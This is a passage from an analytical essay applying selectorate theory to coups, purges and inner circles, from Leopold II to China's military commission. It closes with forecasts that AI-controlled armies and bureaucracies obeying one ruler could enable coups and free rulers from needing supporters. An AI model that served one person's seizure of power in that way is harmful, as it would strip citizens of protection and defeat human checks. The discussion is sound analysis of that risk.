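| Experts classify the regime as personalist | −0.6% | No |
| Ruler dominates the security forces and ruling party | +0.1% | No |
| Few formal constraints on the ruler | +0.1% | No |
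| Executive escapes legal and legislative oversight | +0.2% | No |

A loss of 1 percent in one year is small, but if two countries started with the same income and one grew a percentage point faster every year, it would have 64 percent more income than the other after fifty years.

The mixed results may come partly from the measures, which correlate weakly with each other (0.12 to 0.46). Some classify Mao's China as personalist, while others do not. Still, the finding of no income loss with the measure based on control of the security forces fits selectorate theory poorly, because a ruler who depends on a few security chiefs is a standard example of a small coalition.

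Blattman and colleagues also looked for reasons personalist rule might slow growth. When they measured personalism by vetoes, they found that personalist regimes had lower school enrolment and higher child mortality than institutionalised ones, which fits the theory's claim about public goods. When they measured it by offices and party limits, the clearer differences were lower private investment and more riots. Investment may be lower simply because investors fear that an unchecked ruler will seize their property.

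Personalist rule is different from rule by a small winning coalition. A junta of three generals has a tiny coalition, but a strong military hierarchy could make its rule institutionalised. Blattman and colleagues find no reliable difference in growth between institutionalised autocracies and democracies. Unless those autocracies all have large coalitions, this suggests that limits on the ruler matter at least as much for growth as the number of people he must satisfy.

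### Votes in Tanzania and Hong Kong

Comparing districts within one country avoids many of these problems because the districts share a national government. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared Tanzanian districts after the 2005 election, whose voting rules let them measure W in votes.

The Tanzanian parliament had 323 seats, so a majority took 162, but voters directly elected only 232 members. The president could rely on 16 others who held their seats by appointment or through the Zanzibar assembly. His party also received a share of 75 seats for women, in proportion to the seats it had won. If x is the number of elected members he needed, then

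x + 75 · (x/232) + 16 = 162

which comes to 111 after rounding up, slightly less than half of the elected seats. Each of the 111 needed only more votes than any single rival. Ten or more parties typically competed for a seat, and if ten were evenly matched, just over a tenth of the votes would be enough.

Districts that the ruling party could win with fewer votes received more maize vouchers and road construction. Districts where it needed more votes had better access to health care, more homes with electricity, less inequality and lower infant mortality. These differences remained after controlling for poverty, productivity and population. The party's total vote share generally made no difference, which supports the theory's claim that rulers respond to how many votes they need rather than how many they get.

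The result depends partly on which goods count as private. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith treat roads as private goods and household electricity as a public good, but everyone nearby can use a road, while a power line may reach only some homes. Builders can profit from contracts for both, so that profit doesn't justify classifying them differently.

Wong (2017) studied Hong Kong before and after its return to China in 1997, with Singapore as a comparison. Public goods increased with coalition size, but private goods changed only when supporters' loyalty also changed. This distinction is useful because the cross-national indices can hardly separate coalition size from loyalty. However, the handover changed much else in Hong Kong, and the coalition was far larger than a handful in both Hong Kong and Tanzania.

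### How policy changes during a reign

Selectorate theory also predicts that rulers will provide less as their supporters come to feel secure. Melnick and colleagues tested this with data on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019, comparing each country with itself at different times. The table compares the effects of a longer reign and a larger coalition, in standard deviations of each outcome.

| Outcome | W index rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | Ruler's time in office rises from 1 to 10 years |
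|---|---|---|
| All benefits combined | +1.0 | −0.13 |
| Public goods | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Private share of benefits | −0.25 | +0.1 |
| Freedom of assembly | +1.2 | −0.2 |

All the effects are in the predicted direction, but the effects of time in office are small. Torture also became more common and press freedom declined as rulers stayed in power longer.

The private share can rise without any increase in corruption. Melnick and colleagues measure private goods with a rating of public-sector corruption, so the private share rises if public goods fall and corruption stays the same. They measure public goods by how equally political groups can use public services, so a government that gave everyone equally bad schools could score well. When they used spending on health, education and defence instead, the effects of time in office were in the same direction but not significant.

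Some of the decline may also come from differences between rulers. If rulers who provide little tend to last longer, public goods will look worse late in reigns even if no ruler changes his policy. When Melnick and colleagues compared each ruler only with himself, the effects on freedom of assembly and torture remained significant, but those on public goods and the private share did not. Effects are hard to detect this way because the average ruler lasts only about four years.

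The large effect of W on freedom of assembly should also be discounted somewhat, because part of the relationship is built into the measures. V-Dem's experts rate both freedom of assembly and the independence of opposition parties, and the W index includes the second rating. A government that bans opposition parties will usually ban their rallies too.

### Revenue that needs little labour

The earlier tax example suggested that a ruler with few supporters would still pay for public goods if they raised his revenue, but not if his revenue came from oil. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested how a government's sources of income affect its response to the threat of revolution. Governments funded by natural resources or foreign aid cut public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian. Governments without such income provided more public goods and were more likely to become more democratic.

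Their explanation is that the freedoms that help people organise a revolt also make them more productive, so a ruler who depends on taxes loses revenue by suppressing those freedoms. A ruler who depends on oil loses little, and one who depended on automated production would be in much the same position.

The regressions by Melnick and colleagues partly test the theory. When income from natural resources rises by 10 percent of GDP, public goods fall by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the private share rises by about the same amount. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but the effect is less than half that of a ruler's first ten years in office. Resource income had no clear effect on freedom of assembly or the press. This result does not contradict Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, because their prediction concerns governments under threat, while the regressions average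 over quiet years as well.

Data on foreign aid are harder to interpret than data on oil. Donors often send money to countries that are already in trouble, so a government that represses its people after receiving aid might have done so without it.

None of these tests isolates rulers with very small coalitions, although the theory implies that the source of revenue should matter most for them.

### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

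Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personal ruler of the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908, and he had different people to satisfy in each. During his reign Belgium extended the vote to all adult men, although some had more than one vote. To make villagers in the Congo collect rubber, his agents and the Force Publique took hostages, mutilated people and killed those who resisted.

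Leopold's character cannot fully explain the contrast, because the same cruel and greedy man ruled both places with different results. The contrast is much weaker evidence that the number of his supporters explains the difference.

Leopold had less control over policy in Belgium than in the Congo. He had inherited the Belgian throne and did not need voters to keep it, but ministers who answered to parliament made most domestic policy. Belgium's reforms came largely from politicians who depended on a large coalition, so they are weak evidence of what Leopold would have done if he had needed one. There is also no record of how many officers and officials he needed on his side to rule the Congo.

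In 1908, after an international outcry, Belgium took the Congo from Leopold. The territory and its people were the same, but its government now depended on Belgian voters. The worst abuses of the rubber system declined, which fits the theory, although foreign critics were also pressing for an end to them. Forced labour continued, and the Congolese still had no vote.

Selectorate theory can explain why the improvement was so limited. A large coalition gets public goods because its members use them, and Belgian voters did not use Congolese schools or courts. A larger coalition therefore helps people outside it only if they live in the same society as its members and benefit from the same goods.

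### From thirty supporters to three

The cross-national data contain little about the smallest coalitions. Melnick and colleagues mainly compare a score of 0.4 on the W index, the 25th percentile of their cases, with a score of 0.8, the 70th percentile. A ruler with a handful of supporters would probably score well below 0.4. Spending figures are also missing most often for governments with small coalitions, so the most relevant countries are the most likely to be left out of the analysis.

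Their regressions also assume that every step along the index has the same effect, whereas the basic model predicts a curve. If the model is right, extending the regression line downwards won't show what happens in the smallest coalitions. In the earlier example, a ruler with 500 supporters spends about 27 percent of the budget on public goods and one with 100 spends about 2 percent, which leaves very little to cut. A straight line through cases like these would predict negative spending long before the coalition shrank to three supporters.

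Even an exact count of essential supporters might not show whether spending on public goods falls as a small coalition shrinks further. In the same example, going from ten supporters to three reduces this spending from $1,098 to $309, a drop of less than a tenth of 1 percent of the budget. No national accounts are accurate enough to detect a change that small. The claim that a ruler with three supporters provides fewer public goods than a ruler with ten or thirty is therefore an extrapolation from the model, supported at most by evidence that autocracies provide fewer than democracies.

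The private payment to each supporter changes much more, from $1,098 to $3,431. Data on individual payments should reveal a difference that large, but corruption ratings cover the whole public sector and could stay the same while the money went to fewer people. To test the prediction, researchers would need to know what each member of the inner circle received, for example from leaked bank records or from the property that a new government seized after the ruler fell.

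## Purges, coups and inner circles in real regimes

Purges should reveal more about the smallest coalitions than spending does, because governments usually announce the removal of a general but rarely publish what they pay him. In the basic model, established supporters are safe no matter how few there are, while Tullock expects a small ruling group to keep losing members until only one is left.

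The main statistical studies count purges by ruler and year, so they do not show each member's risk of being purged. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) used news reports to record purges under 438 rulers in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. It counted a purge when a ruler dismissed, demoted or replaced officers or security ministers who might threaten him. This happened in 320 of 3,200 years of rule, or one in ten.

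Even if rulers purged small and large groups equally often, each member of a small group could face more risk. If a ruler removes one supporter at random every ten years, each of three supporters has about a 3 percent chance of losing his place in a given year, and each of thirty has about a 0.3 percent chance. The difference would disappear if the ruler with thirty supporters removed ten at a time.

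Records of individual careers would give a better answer. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews 2023) examines which members of the elite a dictator purges after taking power in a regime-changing coup. Researchers could use such data to calculate each member's risk of being purged, but they would also need an estimate of W.

### Coups at middling coalition sizes

Later versions of selectorate theory predict the most coups where coalition members are worst off. In the earlier examples, that was at 51 supporters or more. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated the yearly risk of a coup attempt from the W index, protests, the economy, and the ruler's health and time in office. They used 7,432 annual observations from 162 countries and compared each country with itself over time.

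For a healthy new ruler facing an average level of protest, the estimated risk of a coup is about 7 percentage points higher at a score of 0.47 than at 0.1, and about 10 points higher than at 0.9. This fits the prediction, which *Coups* repeats. But a score of 0.47 usually describes a government whose elections and parties are only partly free, and such governments may have more coups simply because nobody is sure which rules apply.

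The results for illness fit the theory less well. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith count a ruler as sick if he will die of a chronic disease within five years. Illness adds about 6 points to the risk of a coup at a score of 0.5, but at 0.1 the estimate is slightly below zero. The earlier example suggested the opposite pattern, since illness raised the price of three supporters far more than the price of 500. Perhaps rulers with tiny coalitions hide their illnesses better, or can still afford the higher price.

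The estimates explain only about 3 percent of the variation in coups within countries. This is little evidence against the theory, which implies that coups are hard to predict.

Smith tested the predictions about pay, using corruption to measure what supporters receive. Coups were most likely when protest was high and growing, and when corruption was either lower or higher than economic and political conditions would suggest. Unusually high corruption also went with purges, which fits the idea that rulers overpay supporters shortly before dropping some of them. But corruption could also be high because the ruler is too weak to stop officials from stealing, and a weak ruler is an obvious target for a coup.

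### Smaller coalitions after a threat

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith then checked whether W, the index of coalition size, changed when the estimated risk of a coup was high, comparing the year before with two years after in 7,269 cases. Where W was 0.4, a coup risk ten percentage points higher was associated with a fall in W of about 0.04, but where W was 0.1, it was associated with almost no change.

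The evidence that rulers respond to danger by shrinking the coalition therefore comes from mid-sized coalitions. Rulers with the smallest coalitions may not respond this way, or they may do so without the index showing it, because a score of 0.1 has little room to fall.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also inferred purges from falls in the index instead of observing them. This method would miss a ruler's dismissal of half his generals if he left elections, parties and the rules of succession alone, and it would count a ban on the opposition as a purge even if he kept every general.

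A high estimated risk of removal was associated with large increases or decreases in the size of the winning coalition (W) among rulers who stayed in office, but not among those who fell. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest that those who fell failed to act in time, although some may have been planning a purge when the coup came.

When a ruler with a score of 0.1 lost office, the index rose about 0.1 more over the three years than when he stayed in office. Very small coalitions may therefore depend on the ruler who built them.

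### Purges when officers cannot strike back

A purge can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters seized the main government buildings and arrested Sharif within 17 hours. Sudduth therefore argues that rulers purge when a coup is unlikely to succeed.

In Sudduth's model, a purge takes time to work, because dismissed officers keep their friends in the army for a while. The other officers can attempt a coup at once, with a chance p₁ of success, or wait. If there were no purge, their chance in the next period would be p₂. A purge of size c cuts it to p₂/(1 + c), so they put up with the purge as long as

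p₂/(1 + c) ≥ p₁

Suppose officers plotting a coup would have a 20 percent chance of success now and a 40 percent chance next year. The ruler can purge enough of them to cut next year's chance to 20 percent, because waiting then leaves them no worse off than attacking today. If their present chance were only 10 percent, he could cut next year's chance to 10 percent. But if they are already as strong as they will ever be, any purge gives them a reason to attack at once.

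Sudduth expects officers to be weakest just after a successful coup. Everyone has just seen that the new ruler has enough of the army behind him, so potential plotters doubt that others would join them. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969 and within months dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, later attempted a coup, but other officers refused to join him, and Nimeiry's government executed him.

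Sudduth's data show the same pattern. Rulers who came to power in a coup were less likely than other rulers to be overthrown in one during roughly their first two years, and more likely to purge the military during roughly their first five. Settling scores with the old government is not the main reason for these purges, since 303 of the 320 years with purges remain when Sudduth excludes purges of that government's associates.

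Sudduth also estimated each ruler's risk of losing power in a coup and compared it with the usual risk in that ruler's country. Purges were more common, and reached higher ranks, when the risk was below normal. Each extra percentage point of risk lowered the estimated odds of a purge reaching a given rank by about 9 percent.

Causation could also run the other way, with new rulers facing few successful coups because they have purged the officers who would have led them. Sudduth's explanation would be more convincing if the data showed that the officers were weak before the purge.

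In Sudduth's data, the more purges a ruler had already carried out, the more likely he was to carry out another. This also fits poorly with selectorate theory, which predicts that a ruler will replace the people he distrusts soon after taking power and then keep the rest. The pattern may arise simply because some rulers are more suspicious than others, but their supporters still had little reason to think that surviving one purge made them safe.

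### Power after a failed coup

About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed. In *The Rush To Personalize*, Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin studied what dictators did after surviving one, using data on 139 failed coups from dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They measured personalist rule on a scale from 0 to 1, based on eight signs that the ruler controlled the security forces and the ruling party.

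The score rose by an average of 0.06 in a year when the ruler survived a coup attempt, compared with 0.009 in other years. Most of the increase came within two years. The increase was clearest in the security forces, where rulers promoted loyalists, created private guards and purged rivals. The result for the security forces held when Timoneda and colleagues left purges out of the score. Over longer periods, the effect was weaker and often not statistically significant.

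They also compared 23 rulers who survived a coup attempt with similar rulers who had never faced a failed one. The two groups' scores had followed similar paths before the attempts, but a year afterward the survivors' scores were about 0.06 higher. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars had no such effect, so violence alone does not seem to explain the increase.

Timoneda and colleagues argue that a failed coup exposes the ruler's enemies and weakens them. It also frightens supporters who stayed loyal, since they would have lost their positions if another faction had won. These supporters may then accept changes that make the ruler safer, even if the changes leave them with less influence over him.

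The ruling councils of Libya and Algeria both shrank. Libya's Revolutionary Command Council had twelve members until some of them attempted a coup against Muammar Gaddafi in 1975. Gaddafi cut the council to five and abolished it two years later. In Algeria, Houari Boumédiène led a council of 26 after taking power in 1965. In December 1967 he dismissed or reassigned five members from a rival faction, and within days their leader, Colonel Tahar Zbiri, sent tanks towards the capital, but loyal forces stopped them. The council had 14 members by 1970 and eight by 1978.

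Both cases resemble Tullock's account, in which the group shrinks as failed challengers are removed. If members have nearly equal power, Acemoglu and colleagues' model predicts that a council of 26 will shrink to 15 and stop there, and that a council of 12 will shrink to seven. Algeria's council came close to 15 but kept shrinking, and Libya's disappeared. However, their members were far from equal in power, and Boumédiène and Gaddafi gained more with each failed challenge, a change the model does not include.

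In 1971, Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone survived a coup attempt by army officers. He brought in 200 to 300 soldiers from neighbouring Guinea to protect him and paid his remaining loyal troops about 40,000 leones to accept the foreigners and give up their weapons. He then created a separate security force. A ruler who can find other people to fight for him can therefore make his officers less essential without removing them.

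### Motive and opportunity

The studies disagree about when rulers concentrate power, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Cases | What it measures | When power becomes more concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and Smith | 162 countries, including democracies | Change in the W index over three years | When the risk of a coup is high |
| Sudduth | 438 rulers in 111 authoritarian countries | Purges of officers and security ministers | When the risk of losing power in a coup is below the country's norm |
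| Timoneda and colleagues | Dictatorships in 114 countries | Personalist control of the security forces and ruling party | After a coup fails |

"Coup risk" also means different things in the two studies. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate the chance that someone attempts a coup, successful or not, while Sudduth estimates the chance that a coup removes the ruler. A ruler who faces many hostile but badly organised officers has a high risk of an attempt but a low risk of losing power. Both studies would predict a purge in that case. A failed coup creates much the same situation because it reveals hostility and leaves the plotters too weak to try again soon.

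The disagreement matters most when officers are both hostile and strong. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect the ruler to purge them, while Sudduth expects him to leave them alone because they would strike back. Boumédiène acted against Zbiri when Zbiri was gaining control of the army, which fits Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's account. Zbiri struck back, which shows why a ruler might hesitate, although he had less military support than he thought.

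To tell whether rulers purge in response to danger or wait for an opportunity, researchers would need to measure officers' hostility separately from their chance of carrying out a successful coup, before each purge. If a pay cut angers the officers but doesn't change their chance of success, a ruler who responds to danger should purge more, while one who waits for an opportunity should not. If half the army's tanks are abroad for six months, the ruler who waits for an opportunity should purge before they return, and the one who responds to danger has less reason to do so.

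Monthly records of purges, troop deployments and known plots would make such comparisons possible. The records would also have to include plots that officers abandoned and purges that rulers considered but never ordered. Otherwise, a quiet year could mean that the officers were content, that they were afraid, or that the ruler was afraid of them. Secret police files that become public after a regime falls, such as the Ba'ath Party archives from Iraq, may contain some of these cases.

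### Three rulers of Rome

Histories of individual ruling groups can show the order in which members fell, which is missing from the statistics. But the well-known groups are often known because they ended in violence, and councils that shared power quietly for years attract less attention. A list of well-known cases will therefore make collapse look more common than it is.

In 43 BC, Mark Antony, Octavian and Lepidus formed the second Roman triumvirate and took joint control of the state. Each commanded his own legions. According to the ancient historian Appian, they planned to give Antony and Octavian twenty legions each for the coming war against Julius Caesar's assassins and to leave Lepidus with three in Italy.

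In the junta model, those three legions would have been enough to protect Lepidus, because as long as Antony and Octavian were slightly unequal, the weaker would have needed him as an ally against the stronger. The three men did stay together for seven years, although the other two soon took Lepidus's provinces and gave him Africa instead. They also had enemies to fight for most of that time, which the model leaves out.

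The last of these enemies in the west was Sextus Pompey, who held Sicily. After Sextus's defeat in 36 BC, Lepidus took over many of the defeated troops, which brought his own army to about 22 legions, and claimed the island. Octavian entered Lepidus's camp and persuaded the soldiers to change sides. Lepidus lost his army, his provinces and his share of power, but Octavian let him live.

Tullock's critics would measure Lepidus's power incorrectly that day, as would anyone applying selectorate theory. He had more legions than ever before, but they were no use to him once the soldiers preferred Octavian. Antony was far away in the east and had no chance to vote against Lepidus's removal. Octavian kept Lepidus's troops and territory, and Antony complained that he had received no share.

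Octavian and Antony remained in power together for about five more years, until Octavian defeated Antony at Actium in 31 BC. Antony killed himself the following year. The reduction from three rulers to two and then one fits Tullock's prediction. The end of the pair also fits his critics' model, in which two rulers are never stable, but Lepidus's fall shows that their reasoning offers a ruler little protection when another can win over his troops.

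An earlier Roman alliance is a cleaner test of the claim about pairs. Crassus, who had shared influence with Pompey and Julius Caesar, died fighting the Parthians in 53 BC. Neither ally had removed him, but the two were at war with each other four years later. They had other quarrels, so Crassus's death was probably only part of the reason.

### The Argentine juntas

In March 1976, the commanders of Argentina's army, navy and air force, General Jorge Videla, Admiral Emilio Massera and Brigadier Orlando Agosti, overthrew President Isabel Perón and formed a junta. They chose Videla as president, and the services divided government posts among themselves.

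All three original members had left the junta by early 1979. Each handed his seat to the next commander of his service, so the junta still had three members. Videla remained president until his term ended in 1981. The junta removed his successor, General Roberto Viola, after less than nine months.

General Leopoldo Galtieri, who had pushed Viola aside, became president while keeping command of the army and his seat on the junta. This was the closest any of them came to one-man rule. He invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and after Britain defeated his forces in June, his fellow generals forced him out. The navy and air force withdrew from the junta, which left the army to choose the next president, General Reynaldo Bignone. Both services rejoined within a few months, and civilian rule returned in December 1983.

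Tullock's prediction fails for Argentina's junta. Ambitious members did challenge each other, but other officers took the losers' seats and no winner could keep the power he gained. The defeat in the Falklands makes it impossible to know whether Galtieri would have lasted longer in peacetime.

His critics' model explains Argentina little better. The army had more men than the navy and air force combined, so if each commander's power matched the size of his force, the model predicts that the army would have ruled alone from the start. If each commander has one vote instead, it predicts that any two would expel the third. Both versions assume that nobody from outside can join, but in Argentina, when an admiral was removed, another replaced him and commanded the same ships and sailors.

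This arrangement protected the services much better than it protected their commanders. A member of the junta could expect to leave within a few years, but his colleagues could not divide his service's posts and budget among themselves. They therefore had less to gain from removing him than junta members do in the model.

### China's Central Military Commission

Xi Jinping, the Communist Party leader, chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. In late 2022 the commission had six other members, all generals or admirals. The table lists what has happened to all seven since then.

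| Member in late 2022 | Position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still chairman |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from March 2023 | Removed in October 2023 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspended in November 2024, removed in June 2025 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expelled from the party in October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, removed in August |
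| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Under investigation from January 2026, removed in August |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of military discipline | Promoted to vice-chairman in October 2025 |

The investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu became public in January, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). Their removal on 28 August left the Central Military Commission with two active members, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). At the end of October, the party promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, its top governing body, but added no other general to the commission. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) describes him as the commission's only member besides Xi.

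Five of the six officers who served under Xi therefore lost their places in about four years. A constant risk of roughly one in three each year would produce similar losses. In the earlier example, a ruler whose supporters faced a much lower risk already had to pay them several times as much to keep them loyal.

Xi has instead punished officers for taking bribes, which selectorate theory expects rulers to tolerate. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) that the party expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu in September for taking huge bribes, forming cliques and being disloyal. The bribery may well have been real, but where many officers take bribes, a ruler can use the charge against almost anyone he distrusts. The charge therefore reveals little about why Xi chose these men.

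The purges fit Sudduth's argument better than the idea that high pay must make up for high risk. Officers whom the party watches closely may have little chance of organising a coup, so Xi could remove them without first buying the loyalty of the rest. He removed the most senior of them, Zhang Youxia, only after three others had gone. Xi may have been cautious, or investigators may have reached Zhang last.

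The commission has shrunk almost as far as Tullock would predict, but it was never a junta of near-equals. Xi already dominated it in 2022, and its members owed their positions to the party he led. If their troops would obey Xi over them, the critics' model also predicts one-man rule, so the case is consistent with both models. Some observers speculated that Zhang Youxia welcomed the earlier removals. If he did, he made the mistake that the weakest member of the three-man junta avoids by refusing to help expel a colleague.

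Xi's W may still be larger than one even though only two members remain on the commission. He needs people to command his forces, and some of them may be essential without holding a seat. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands by August, while acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts. If the new commanders inherit the authority of the men they replaced, Xi has changed his supporters without greatly reducing the number he needs.

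## How automated enforcement changes the predictions

Xi Jinping has removed almost every general on the Central Military Commission, but he still needs officers to command his forces. Several researchers expect that machines could eventually do the work of officers, soldiers, police and officials. If the machines obeyed only the ruler, he might need very few supporters, or none.

### Forecasts of rule without human enforcers

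*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest case that advanced AI could end a ruler's dependence on other people. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. AI systems that outperform human experts and control robots could replace all three groups. If someone built these systems to obey one person, that person could stage a coup without persuading any soldiers, then replace the allies who had helped.

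Such loyalty probably won't be the default, according to the report, because many people would push for military AI that obeys the law. But a head of state who is already commander-in-chief can cite that role to justify demanding obedience, and a war could rush the decision.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the same argument more briefly. It cites *The Logic of Political Survival* for the claim that dictators depend on a coalition that can abandon them. In one passage it forecasts that a loyal automated army, police force and bureaucracy would end the dictator's need for a coalition, and in another that leaders could rely on "a much smaller coalition". Selectorate theory treats these as very different situations.

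Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the same premise in *Gradual Disempowerment*, without using selectorate theory. They argue that even totalitarian states need people to staff the security services, and that those people can overthrow the government, stand aside while others do so, or refuse particular orders. They draw on the historian Charles Tilly's work on how states came to depend on their citizens, and on research into states that depend on oil income. They are also less sure that a human would end up in charge, since politicians might keep their titles while AI systems made the real decisions. Selectorate theory assumes a ruler, so it applies only if a person stays in command.

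Two other works also argue that automation makes governments less dependent on people, though neither uses selectorate theory. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, argues that elites extended the vote largely because they needed willing soldiers and educated workers, and that automation would remove both reasons. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post, describes something close to W, the size of the winning coalition. It argues that a government that needs fewer people for surveillance, policing and war has fewer people whose refusal can constrain it.

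The political scientist Erik Gartzke set out an earlier coalition model in *Democracy and Robots*, a set of slides from about 2018. In this model, a government takes what it can from the economy, shares it with a "winning coalition" and represses everyone else, unless repression costs more than it brings in. Military automation makes repression cheaper, so governments take more. Gartzke makes an exception for knowledge work, because a government cannot easily force people to think well and has to reward them instead.

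Gartzke uses selectorate theory's term, but his argument is about how people outside the coalition are treated, not about the coalition's size. None of these works calculates what a ruler would have to pay as human enforcers disappeared. The basic model can give rough answers if we consider separately how their disappearance affects the number of supporters the ruler needs (W), the number of people who could fill those places (S) and the budget (R).

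### When only W falls

Suppose a ruler depends on 100 unit commanders out of a selectorate of 1,000 officers. In the earlier example, he spends 3.9 percent of his $1 million budget on them, half of it as public goods. Machines then replace the units, and he needs only three officers to direct the machines, a job any of the 1,000 could do.

In this case, as the earlier table shows, the ruler's spending falls to 1.06 percent of the budget, and public goods fall from about $19,600 to $309. Most of the loss to the public in this example therefore comes before the ruler can do without supporters altogether.

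The machines need no reward. One can leave them out of the coalition, as here, or count them as supporters whose affinity for the ruler is so strong that he can keep their loyalty without rewarding them. Among humans that exception might cover a few brothers, but it could cover an entire army of machines.

### When few people can run the machines

A thousand officers may be able to command infantry, but perhaps only five people understand the system that controls the robots. The selectorate (S) then shrinks along with the winning coalition (W), which weakens the loyalty norm, so the ruler has to pay coalition members more.

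The table uses the earlier formula with the same prices and patience. When W is three, the formula works only if the selectorate has at least five members, because a challenger who lures away one supporter still has to find two outsiders.

| People able to do the job (S) | Share of budget needed if W is 3 | Share of budget needed if W is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.06% | 1.02% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
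| 5 | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 2 | – | 3.4% |
| 1 | – | 100% |

A ruler who replaced a coalition of 100 commanders, drawn from 1,000 officers, with three engineers, drawn from five, would therefore raise spending from 3.9 to 4.9 percent of the budget. Nearly all of that spending would go to the engineers, at about $16,000 each. Spending on public goods would still fall, from about $19,600 to $1,400.

The last row describes a ruler who needs one helper and cannot replace him. The helper loses nothing by defecting, because any new ruler would need him just as much, so he can accept whichever offer is higher. Since a challenger will promise the whole budget, the ruler has to offer the whole budget too. In the example, about $990,000 goes to the helper and $10,000 to public goods, and the ruler keeps only the office. Patience makes no difference, because the helper's future is equally secure under either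 ruler. Zeilberger reaches the same result for supporters who are equally insecure under both rulers.

Once a second person is trained to do the job, the ruler needs to spend only 3.4 percent of the budget, or 45 percent if the supporter is impatient and values the next round half as much as this one. The ruler therefore has a strong reason to insist that an irreplaceable engineer train a deputy, which the engineer has an equally strong reason to resist.

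An irreplaceable helper also leaves the ruler with no protection against bad luck. The formula for an established ruler's advantage over a challenger gives a ruler with one supporter about 900 if 1,000 people could do the supporter's job, about 820 if two could, and zero if only one could. With zero advantage, even the smallest setback could bring him down.

The basic model probably understates the danger, because the supporters in it choose between rulers but never become rulers. A person who alone can direct the army might prefer ruling to accepting even the whole budget. In the junta model, the weaker member of a pair never survives. If the engineer really controls the machines, the engineer is the stronger member and the president is the one at risk.

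When several people are irreplaceable, the result depends on what each can do alone. Suppose three engineers each hold a code. In the 2002 version of the model, a challenger must assemble a full coalition of his own, here all three engineers, so the ruler survives if he keeps just one of them. In the 2008 version by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, the ruler falls if any one member of his coalition backs the challenger, so he must match the challenger's full offer to all three, which takes the whole budget.

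A control system could resemble either version. If a rival needs every code to command the machines, the ruler is safer with three code-holders than with one. If any single code can switch the machines off while the rival takes power, each extra code-holder is another person who can bring the ruler down.

### When revenue grows

Automation could also raise R, the ruler's budget. Under the square-root formula, this leaves the percentages unchanged, because a challenger can promise the larger budget too. If R rises tenfold, a ruler with three supporters out of 1,000 spends about $106,000 instead of $10,600. Each supporter gets about $34,000 a round and the ruler keeps $9.9 million. Public goods rise to about $3,100, so outsiders gain something from growth, although the ruler takes almost all of it.

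That calculation assumes that a usurper could use the new wealth at once. He might not be able to if the factories and robots obeyed only the old ruler. Suppose it took him a round to gain control of them, and until then he had only a tenth of the budget to give away. He could promise a defector much less, so the ruler would need to spend only a tenth as much on his supporters.

This protection would work well against a general or a finance minister, but it would do little against the engineer who knew how to transfer control, since he could bring the revenue with him when he defected.

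### When the ruler needs nobody

In the 2002 model, a challenger can depose the ruler only by leaving him with fewer than W loyal supporters. When W is zero, this is impossible, so the ruler stays in office whatever he offers. Because the model assumes that he wants only office and money, and that his budget is fixed, he spends nothing on anyone.

The spending formula doesn't show this break because it applies only when at least one person is weighing a challenger's offer. Setting W = 0 gives 1 percent of the budget, when the correct figure is zero. Spending therefore approaches 1 percent as the coalition shrinks to a single easily replaced supporter, then drops to zero when the ruler no longer needs that supporter.

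"A coalition of one" can thus describe two opposite situations. A ruler with one irreplaceable helper may have to give away everything, while a ruler who commands the machines himself has no coalition, since W does not include him, and can keep everything. A forecast that one person will control the army could mean either situation.

The distinction also affects how much a ruler gains by automating his last supporter's job. He saves about $10,200 out of a $1 million budget if 1,000 people could do that job, but the whole budget if only one person could. He therefore has little financial reason to replace supporters who are already cheap, though he may still want to be rid of people who could overthrow him.

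Bueno de Mesquita and Smith list three dangers to a ruler: rivals within the system, mass movements and foreign enemies. Removing W would protect him only from rivals. Automated police could make a revolt much less likely to succeed and more dangerous to join, but the ruler would still need to defend the country against other states, and his subjects would share in that protection. Forethought raises the possibility that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could lead to control over the rest of the world, which would remove the foreign danger too.

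### Supporters who see the machines coming

A ruler who intends to replace his supporters with machines still needs them until the machines are ready. A place in his coalition is worth less if it will soon disappear, and so is a place in a challenger's coalition if the challenger would use the same machines. The promise of future rewards then does less to keep supporters loyal, so the ruler has to pay them more now.

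The arithmetic is the same as for supporters who fear a purge. If machines have an even chance in each round of making all supporters permanently unnecessary, keeping three supporters costs 31 percent of the budget instead of about 1 percent.

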